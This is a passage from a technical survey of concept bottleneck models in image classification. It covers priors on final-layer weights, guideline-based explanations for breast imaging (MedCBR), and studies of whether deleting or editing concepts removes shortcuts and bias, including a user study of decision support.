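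Even with good concept scores, the final layer can learn the wrong connections from confounded data. If a harmless sign of age is common among the diseased patients in training, the layer may count it as evidence of disease. KnoBo tries to prevent this by having a language model state in advance whether each concept should count for or against each class.

The language model gives every pair of class y and concept c a value p_yc of +1 or −1. Training then adds a penalty for weights w_yc that depart from these values:

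L_prior = (1 / NK) Σ_y Σ_c |tanh(w_yc) − p_yc|

N is the number of classes and K is the number of concepts. Tanh maps any weight to a value between −1 and 1. A weight of 0.5 becomes about 0.46, so its penalty is 0.54 if the language model assigned +1 and 1.46 if it assigned −1. The final layer can still learn a weight with the opposite sign to the one the language model assigned, but only if the data support it strongly enough to outweigh the penalty.

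Without this penalty, KnoBo's overall score fell from 73.7 to 71.7 percent on X-rays but only from 78.2 to 78.1 percent on skin lesions. The penalty raised accuracy on the reversed test images and slightly lowered it on images with the training pairing, as one would expect if it discourages shortcuts. It also requires the language model to label every concept as evidence for or against a disease, even concepts that have no bearing on it.

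### Prompting instead of training

Large vision-language models make it possible to skip training altogether. *A Two-Step Concept-Based Approach for Enhanced Interpretability and Trust* did this for skin lesions in 2024. A vision-language model first predicts the clinical findings, then a language model makes the diagnosis from them. The method needs only a few annotated examples, and a doctor can correct a finding before the second step.

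CBVLM, by Patrício and colleagues, extended this kind of prompting to chest X-rays and retinal images in 2025. Both CBVLM and VH-CBM improved with a few labelled images, which suggests that a little expert labelling helps more than a longer list of generated concepts.

### Clinical guidelines

A list of findings doesn't show how doctors combine them. Breast radiologists use BI-RADS, a standard system for describing what a scan shows and rating how likely it is to be cancer. It treats a lump with an oval shape and a clear edge as probably harmless, for example, and a spiky edge as suspicious. Harmanani and colleagues built these rules into a system called MedCBR, which works in three stages:

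1. A vision-language model receives a scan, the findings that experts labelled in it, the diagnosis and the guideline. It writes a report that connects the findings with the diagnosis.
2. CLIP trains on the scans and reports. At the same time, it learns to predict the findings and the diagnosis from the image.
3. For a new scan, a language model receives the predicted findings, the predicted diagnosis and the guideline, and writes an explanation.

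The first stage depends on people to label what each image shows. For the ultrasound scans, a trained radiologist labelled 15 findings in each of 1,875 images. Harmanani and colleagues first gave the vision-language model only the scan, but its reports were fluent and often wrong. Adding the guideline improved the reports' structure but did not fully correct the factual errors. The team then added the radiologist's labels, and a radiologist checked all the finished reports.

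MedCBR reached an AUC of 0.942 on ultrasound and 0.840 on mammograms, slightly above the 0.935 and 0.824 of the best CLIP network without concepts. Without the guideline-based reports, the same design scored only slightly lower, at 0.936 and 0.832.

The datasets have expert labels, so Harmanani and colleagues could also check the concept scores. MedCBR predicted the findings better than an ordinary CBM, BiomedCLIP or a large general CLIP model. The general CLIP model did better than BiomedCLIP overall but had trouble with findings that depend on how a scan is made, such as the brightness of tissue on ultrasound and calcium deposits on mammograms.

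A radiologist then judged the written explanations for 20 cases without seeing the true diagnoses. One score measured how many findings were interpreted correctly under BI-RADS, and another how well the explanation combined them. The table gives these scores beside each model's sensitivity, the share of cancers it detected. The first figure in each pair is for ultrasound and the second for mammograms.

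| Model | Cancers detected | Findings interpreted correctly | Findings combined correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL with the guideline | 30.0%, 42.0% | 100%, 100% | 100%, 95.0% |
| MedGemma with the guideline | 35.0%, 45.0% | 100%, 100% | 100%, 100% |
| MedCBR | 82.5%, 78.7% | 95.4%, 95.2% | 98.3%, 87.5% |

MedGemma, a medical vision-language model, got perfect scores for its explanations but missed more than half of the cancers. It applied the guideline correctly to findings that often weren't in the scan. A doctor who read only the explanations would have had no reason to doubt them, so rating explanations can't replace checking the findings against the image.

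MedCBR's explanations have a related weakness. The system predicts the diagnosis from the image features, not from the findings, and the prompt for the explanation tells the language model to assume the diagnosis is correct. For one mammogram, the predicted findings included clustered calcium deposits of a suspicious shape, but the predicted diagnosis was "benign". The explanation suggested that other factors may have been considered. The diagnosis was right, but the language model had no information about how the system had reached it.

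Correcting a finding in MedCBR can change the explanation but not the diagnosis. Harmanani and colleagues also trained a version that predicts the diagnosis only from the findings, as a CBM should, so a doctor can change the diagnosis by correcting a finding. With the guideline-based reports, this version reached an AUC of 0.920 on ultrasound and 0.831 on mammograms, about 0.02 and 0.01 lower than the original.

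## Can people find and remove bias by editing concepts?

A doctor who corrects a finding changes the diagnosis for that scan only. If the model has learned a shortcut, it will repeat the mistake on other patients until the model itself is changed. A CBM seems well suited to this kind of repair because its final layer has a readable weight for every concept. If "dog" counts as evidence for a table, a person can find that weight and set it to zero.

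Yuksekgonul and colleagues built Post-hoc CBM partly to let people find and remove bias. They first checked whether they could see known biases in the model's weights, using COCO-Stuff, where some objects often appear together. With CLIP concepts, they found "dining table" among the top five concepts for "cup", and "toilet" among those for "hair drier". A bias can show up this way only if the concept list includes a phrase for it.

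### Deleting a known shortcut

Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested the repair by planting shortcuts in the training data using MetaShift, a collection of photographs grouped by what they show besides the main object. In one of ten scenarios, every training photograph of a table also showed a dog, while the test photographs of tables showed cats instead. The models in this test used concepts learned from labelled example images, not CLIP concepts.

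The researchers knew which concept was the shortcut and compared three repairs:

- Pruning sets the concept's weight for the affected class to zero.
- Pruning with rescaling also enlarges the class's remaining positive weights until they add up to the old total. If "dog" had a weight of 3 and two other concepts had 2 and 1, the new weights would be 0, 4 and 2.
- Fine-tuning retrains the final layer on photographs like those in the test, which a user usually doesn't have.

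| Model | Unedited | Pruned | Pruned and rescaled | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts only | 65.6% | 68.6% | 75.0% | 85.9% |
| Concepts and residual | 65.7% | 67.2% | 71.3% | 86.1% |

Pruning alone raised accuracy by three points on average, but lowered it in three of the ten scenarios. Rescaling brought the gain to almost half that of fine-tuning. However, these accuracies appear to be measured only on the class with the shortcut. Larger weights make the model predict that class more often, which may explain part of the gain while lowering accuracy on the other four classes.

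Editing helped less in the models with a residual, which still receives information about the dog after someone has deleted the concept.

### Letting people choose what to delete

In practice, nobody tells the user which concept is the shortcut, so Yuksekgonul and colleagues asked 30 volunteer machine learning practitioners and researchers to edit models in nine new scenarios. The models used CLIP concepts from ConceptNet. The planted shortcuts included cats with keyboards, snow with cars and fireplaces with televisions.

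The volunteers saw the five classes and the ten concepts with the largest positive weights for the affected class. They chose which concepts to delete without learning what the shortcut was or how accurate the model was. On average, they deleted 3.65 concepts per scenario and took 34 seconds.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues compared the volunteers' choices with two automatic pruning methods that deleted the same number of concepts from the same ten. One method chose concepts at random. The other, called greedy pruning, repeatedly deleted the concept whose removal raised test accuracy most, so it used information the volunteers didn't have.

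| Model | Unedited | Random pruning | Volunteers | Greedy pruning | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts only | 62.0% | 60.4% | 71.9% | 74.0% | 82.4% |
| Concepts and residual | 64.2% | 62.2% | 73.6% | 76.6% | 85.6% |

Each of the 30 volunteers improved accuracy on average across the scenarios, and eight improved it in every scenario. The volunteers' pruning raised accuracy on the affected class by nearly ten points, while random pruning slightly lowered accuracy, so their choice of concepts mattered. This time, the residual made almost no difference to the gain.

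The volunteers' edits didn't worsen results on the other classes. Across all five classes, the published results for the models without a residual average 80.3 percent before editing and 82.2 percent after. Fine-tuning averages 79.9 percent because its gains on the affected class came with losses on other classes.

The gain varied widely between scenarios. Accuracy rose from 52 to 79 percent on keyboards, but only from 42 to 46 percent on televisions. The volunteers also had help that a real user might lack. The researchers had told them which class to examine, and every shortcut was an object or setting with an everyday name.

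### When deletion makes the model worse

*Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (Enouen and Galhotra, 2025) reports much less encouraging results with Post-hoc CBM and CLIP concepts. It used two datasets. In Waterbirds, which is synthetic, most waterbirds have a water background and most landbirds have a land background. The other dataset contains cats and dogs photographed indoors or outdoors. Six computer science students deleted the concepts they considered spurious.

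The table gives average accuracy, then accuracy on the worst group, the combination of class and background on which the model is least accurate.

| Model | Waterbirds: average, worst group | Cats and dogs: average, worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 63.5%, 25.8% | 92.9%, 84.5% |
| Concepts deleted | 61.2%, 13.9% | 89.0%, 73.9% |
| Concepts deleted, final layer retrained | 66.9%, 33.2% | 93.1%, 84.4% |
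| CBDebug | 73.6%, 51.9% | 93.4%, 89.3% |

Deleting the concepts lowered accuracy on the worst group in both datasets, although the results varied widely between sessions. Enouen and Galhotra suspect this is because their models used only 10 to 30 concepts. A model that relied on the background may have learned little about the birds, so it has little left to classify them with once the background concepts are gone.

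Retraining the final layer without the deleted concepts helped on Waterbirds, but it also brought in new background concepts. For waterbirds, "beach", "harbor" and "lake" disappeared from the top five concepts and "water" appeared. For landbirds, "bamboo" replaced "forest" and "tree".

Two students deciding what to delete from the same model agreed on only 51 percent of the concepts for Waterbirds and 45 percent for cats and dogs, so the result of an edit may depend heavily on who makes it.

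CBDebug, Enouen and Galhotra's own method, uses the deleted concepts to change the training data:

1. It scores every training image on the deleted concepts.
2. It makes a second copy of the data in which the class labels are shuffled, so that the deleted concepts no longer go with either class.
3. It trains a small classifier to estimate the probability η that a given combination of scores and class comes from the shuffled copy.
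4. It gives each image the weight η/(1 − η) and retrains the final layer.

A waterbird in a forest is rare in the real data and more common in the shuffled copy. If its η is 0.8, it gets a weight of 4, while a waterbird on a beach with an η of 0.4 gets about 0.67. CBDebug also blends some low-weight images with pictures of a deleted concept, such as bamboo. On Waterbirds, it doubled the worst group's accuracy to 51.9 percent, which is still about the accuracy of guessing between two classes.

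Other attempts to remove background information from Waterbirds classifiers have also had mixed results. *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)* (2024) deleted land concepts such as "bamboo" from CLIP's image vectors. This raised accuracy on waterbirds on land from 48 to 60 percent, still well below the 98 percent that the unedited classifier reached on landbirds on land. *Removing Spurious Concepts from Neural Network Representations via Joint Subspace Estimation* (2023) found that some removal methods can reverse a shortcut. After one of them, the classifier used a water background as evidence that a waterbird was a landbird.

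### Two correlated concepts

Deleting a named concept removes a bias only if no other score in the model carries the same information. A hypothetical model with two concepts, "beach" and "water", shows why. Both scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the correlation between them is r. The model predicts "waterbird" when the two scores add up to more than 0.

Suppose someone deletes "beach" and retrains the final layer by least squares. The new weight for "water" is

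w′_water = w_water + r · w_beach

If r is 0.8 and the original weights are 2 for "beach" and 0 for "water", the new weight for "water" is 1.6. The table shows the effect on a duck in a forest, which scores −1 on both concepts.

| Final layer | Weight for "beach" | Weight for "water" | Total for the duck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| "Beach" deleted | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "Beach" deleted, then retrained | 0 | 1.6 | −1.6 |

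Deleting the concept stops the background from counting against the duck, but retraining brings most of the bias back through another concept. If "water" had started with a weight of 1, some of the bias would have remained even without retraining. The bias disappears only if "water" has no weight of its own and r is zero.

In a long concept list, the information can also be spread so thinly that a person checking the concepts one at a time would have no reason to delete any of them. Suppose 50 concepts each have a correlation of only 0.1 with the deleted score and none with each other. Each accounts for 1 percent of the deleted score's variance, but together they account for half of it.

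Linear final layers readily use such concepts. *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* (2026) added irrelevant concepts whose scores were made from noise and the scores of real concepts. With an average of five concepts per class, a linear layer selected the added concepts at rates of 42 to 78 percent across six datasets, compared with 0 to 24 percent for the paper's own final layer, which uses curves derived from decision trees.

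Deleting a concept should be more effective if the final layer avoids redundant concepts, because fewer of the concepts still in use carry the same information. But if someone deletes "beach" and retrains, "water" is no longer redundant, so even this kind of layer could start using it.

The shortcut can also distort a concept's score. De Felice and colleagues trained models to tell odd digits from even ones using images in which all the odd digits were green, then tested them on images in which the even digits were green. The causal graph in their C²BM prevents colour from influencing the answer, but the model still failed the test because the network that scores the concepts had learned the shortcut. When the researchers supplied the true digit, C²BM was right about 90 percent of the time, well ahead of the other models. Deleting the weight for "green" would likewise leave a distorted score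 for "seven" in place.

### Gender bias in hundreds of concepts

Tong and colleagues ran into this limit with their ImSitu model. The bottleneck had reduced gender bias only slightly, and deleting the 46 most biased concepts before retraining didn't help.

Leakage through the remaining concepts would explain this. The version of CLIP they used describes an image with 512 numbers, and their list had up to 1,976 concepts. With that many concepts, the 46 deleted scores could probably be computed almost exactly from the others.

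For one photograph of a person frying food, 332 concepts contributed to the prediction. The largest contributions came from sensible concepts such as "a stove" and "a kitchen", but the minor concepts also mattered. When Tong and colleagues kept only the 25 largest contributions for each class, the prediction changed from "frying" to "cooking".

Deleting the concepts without retraining worked slightly better. Setting the same 46 scores to zero at test time lowered bias amplification by 0.3 points. Zeroing the scores of the 50 concepts most useful for predicting gender lowered it by 0.5 points. Each set of deletions lowered accuracy by about 0.6 points.

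Two other repairs were more effective. One is a top-k filter, which keeps the k highest concept scores for each image and sets the rest to zero. This removes many of the weak scores that could carry hidden information. With k set to 30, accuracy was 37.5 percent, while a sparse final layer using about 31 concepts reached only around 12 percent. Raising k increased both accuracy and bias.

Adversarial debiasing trains a second network to predict the person's gender from the classifier's output. It trains the classifier to predict the right activity while making the second network fail. This requires gender labels for the training images, which the top-k filter doesn't need.

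| Model | Accuracy, bias amplification | After adversarial debiasing |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier without concepts | 44.10%, 8.68% | 42.83%, 7.21% |
| CBM with a sparse final layer | 41.51%, 8.19% | 40.06%, 6.87% |
| CBM with a top-k filter | 43.35%, 7.84% | 42.69%, 6.29% |

The best CBM amplified bias 28 percent less than the original classifier without concepts, and its accuracy was 1.4 points lower. Adversarial debiasing accounts for more of the reduction in bias than the concepts do, since it lowered the bias of the classifier without concepts by 17 percent.

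Tong and colleagues hoped that the changes in the weights would also show people what the debiasing had done. For "frying", many of the changes made sense, such as less reliance on "a kitchen timer", which could also suggest cooking. But some of the largest changes involved concepts unrelated to frying, so the weights only partly explained how the bias had fallen.

### A bias that the words miss

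In *Strengths and Limitations of Word-Based Task Explainability in Vision Language Models*, Bertolini, Comte and colleagues (2025) planted biases in a set of chest X-rays and checked whether a word-based explanation would reveal them. The task was to detect cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart.

They first trained a linear classifier on the image vectors from a vision-language model. They then approximated its weights β by a combination of word vectors t_j:

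β ≈ Σ_j c_j t_j

A large positive c_j means that the word is associated with disease. This is an explanation of an ordinary classifier, but it is closely related to a CBM. For an image vector x, the approximation gives

x · β ≈ Σ_j c_j (x · t_j)

The right-hand side is a CBM in which x · t_j is the score for a word and c_j is its weight in the final layer.

Bertolini and colleagues tried this with CLIP and with UniMedCLIP, a medical model. In the first experiment, they blurred the images in one class or changed their brightness. Blurring increased the weight for "blurred" in CLIP's explanations but hardly changed it in UniMedCLIP's. Changing the brightness affected the weight for "dark" in CLIP and for "bright" in UniMedCLIP.

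In the second experiment, they made men more common among the diseased patients and less common among the healthy ones, in steps of 5, 15 and 25 percent. This should have raised the weight for "male" and lowered the weight for "female", but both barely changed, and "female" had the higher weight in both models. A user looking for a sex bias would have found none or concluded that it was in the opposite direction.

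Bertolini and colleagues think the explanation failed because the words and the images represent sex differently. An X-ray can show a patient's sex through breast tissue, for example, but the vectors for "male" and "female" may not point towards such features. Both models matched the X-rays more closely with "male", whatever the patient's sex. The images that the method picked as most typical of each word matched the patients' recorded sex poorly. For one woman's X-ray, CLIP focused on nearly the same areas for both words, and not on the breasts.

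Possibly the classifiers didn't use the patient's sex at all, since the imbalance may have been too weak to make it a useful shortcut. Comparing their errors for men and women would have helped show whether they did. Still, the mismatch between words and images is a problem for any CBM that uses these similarities as concept scores. If the score for "male" doesn't reflect the patient's sex, deleting it won't remove a sex bias, because information about sex reaches the diagnosis through other scores.

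### Do people notice wrong concepts?

Editing also depends on whether people look at the concepts and recognise errors. Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, which reports two studies with a total of 705 people recruited online. In one, 363 people judged whether emails were legitimate or fraudulent. In the other, 342 people decided which of two sparrow species a photograph showed.

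Each participant judged ten items, and the CBM was right about eight of them. It used six concepts per task, such as "time pressure" for emails and "striped chest" for birds, and had learned them from annotated data. Bogani and colleagues randomly assigned each participant to one of four kinds of support:

| Support | Accuracy on emails | Accuracy on birds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| The CBM's prediction | 81% | 79% |
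| The prediction and its concepts | 83% | 82% |
| The prediction and concepts that the participant could change | 83% | 83% |

In both tasks, participants who saw the concepts did better than those without support. They also did better overall than participants who saw only the prediction, but that difference was small enough to be due to chance. The concepts did help when the CBM got an email wrong. On those emails, participants who could see but not change the concepts were right 68 percent of the time, compared with 55 percent for those who saw only the prediction.

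In the bird study, participants who could change the concepts corrected 33 percent of the wrong ones and changed 5 percent of the right ones, so they could partly tell the two apart. They were 88 percent accurate on birds for which they had changed a concept and 79 percent accurate on the others. For emails, changing a concept made no difference to accuracy, perhaps because whether an email shows "time pressure" is more a matter of opinion than whether a bird has a striped chest.

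About a third of the participants who could change concepts never did. Excluding these participants raised the group's accuracy on birds to 86 percent, significantly above the 79 percent for participants who saw only the prediction. But people who choose to change concepts may be more careful to begin with. They were also less inclined to agree that the system could do better than a human novice, possibly because they had noticed its mistakes.

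These participants were correcting individual predictions, which is easier than finding a bias in the final layer. The bird study also tested concepts under nearly ideal conditions, because Bogani and colleagues chose photographs in which all six concepts were clearly visible and checked the labels by hand. Users of a CBM with generated concepts would usually have to check a longer list and catch more wrong scores.
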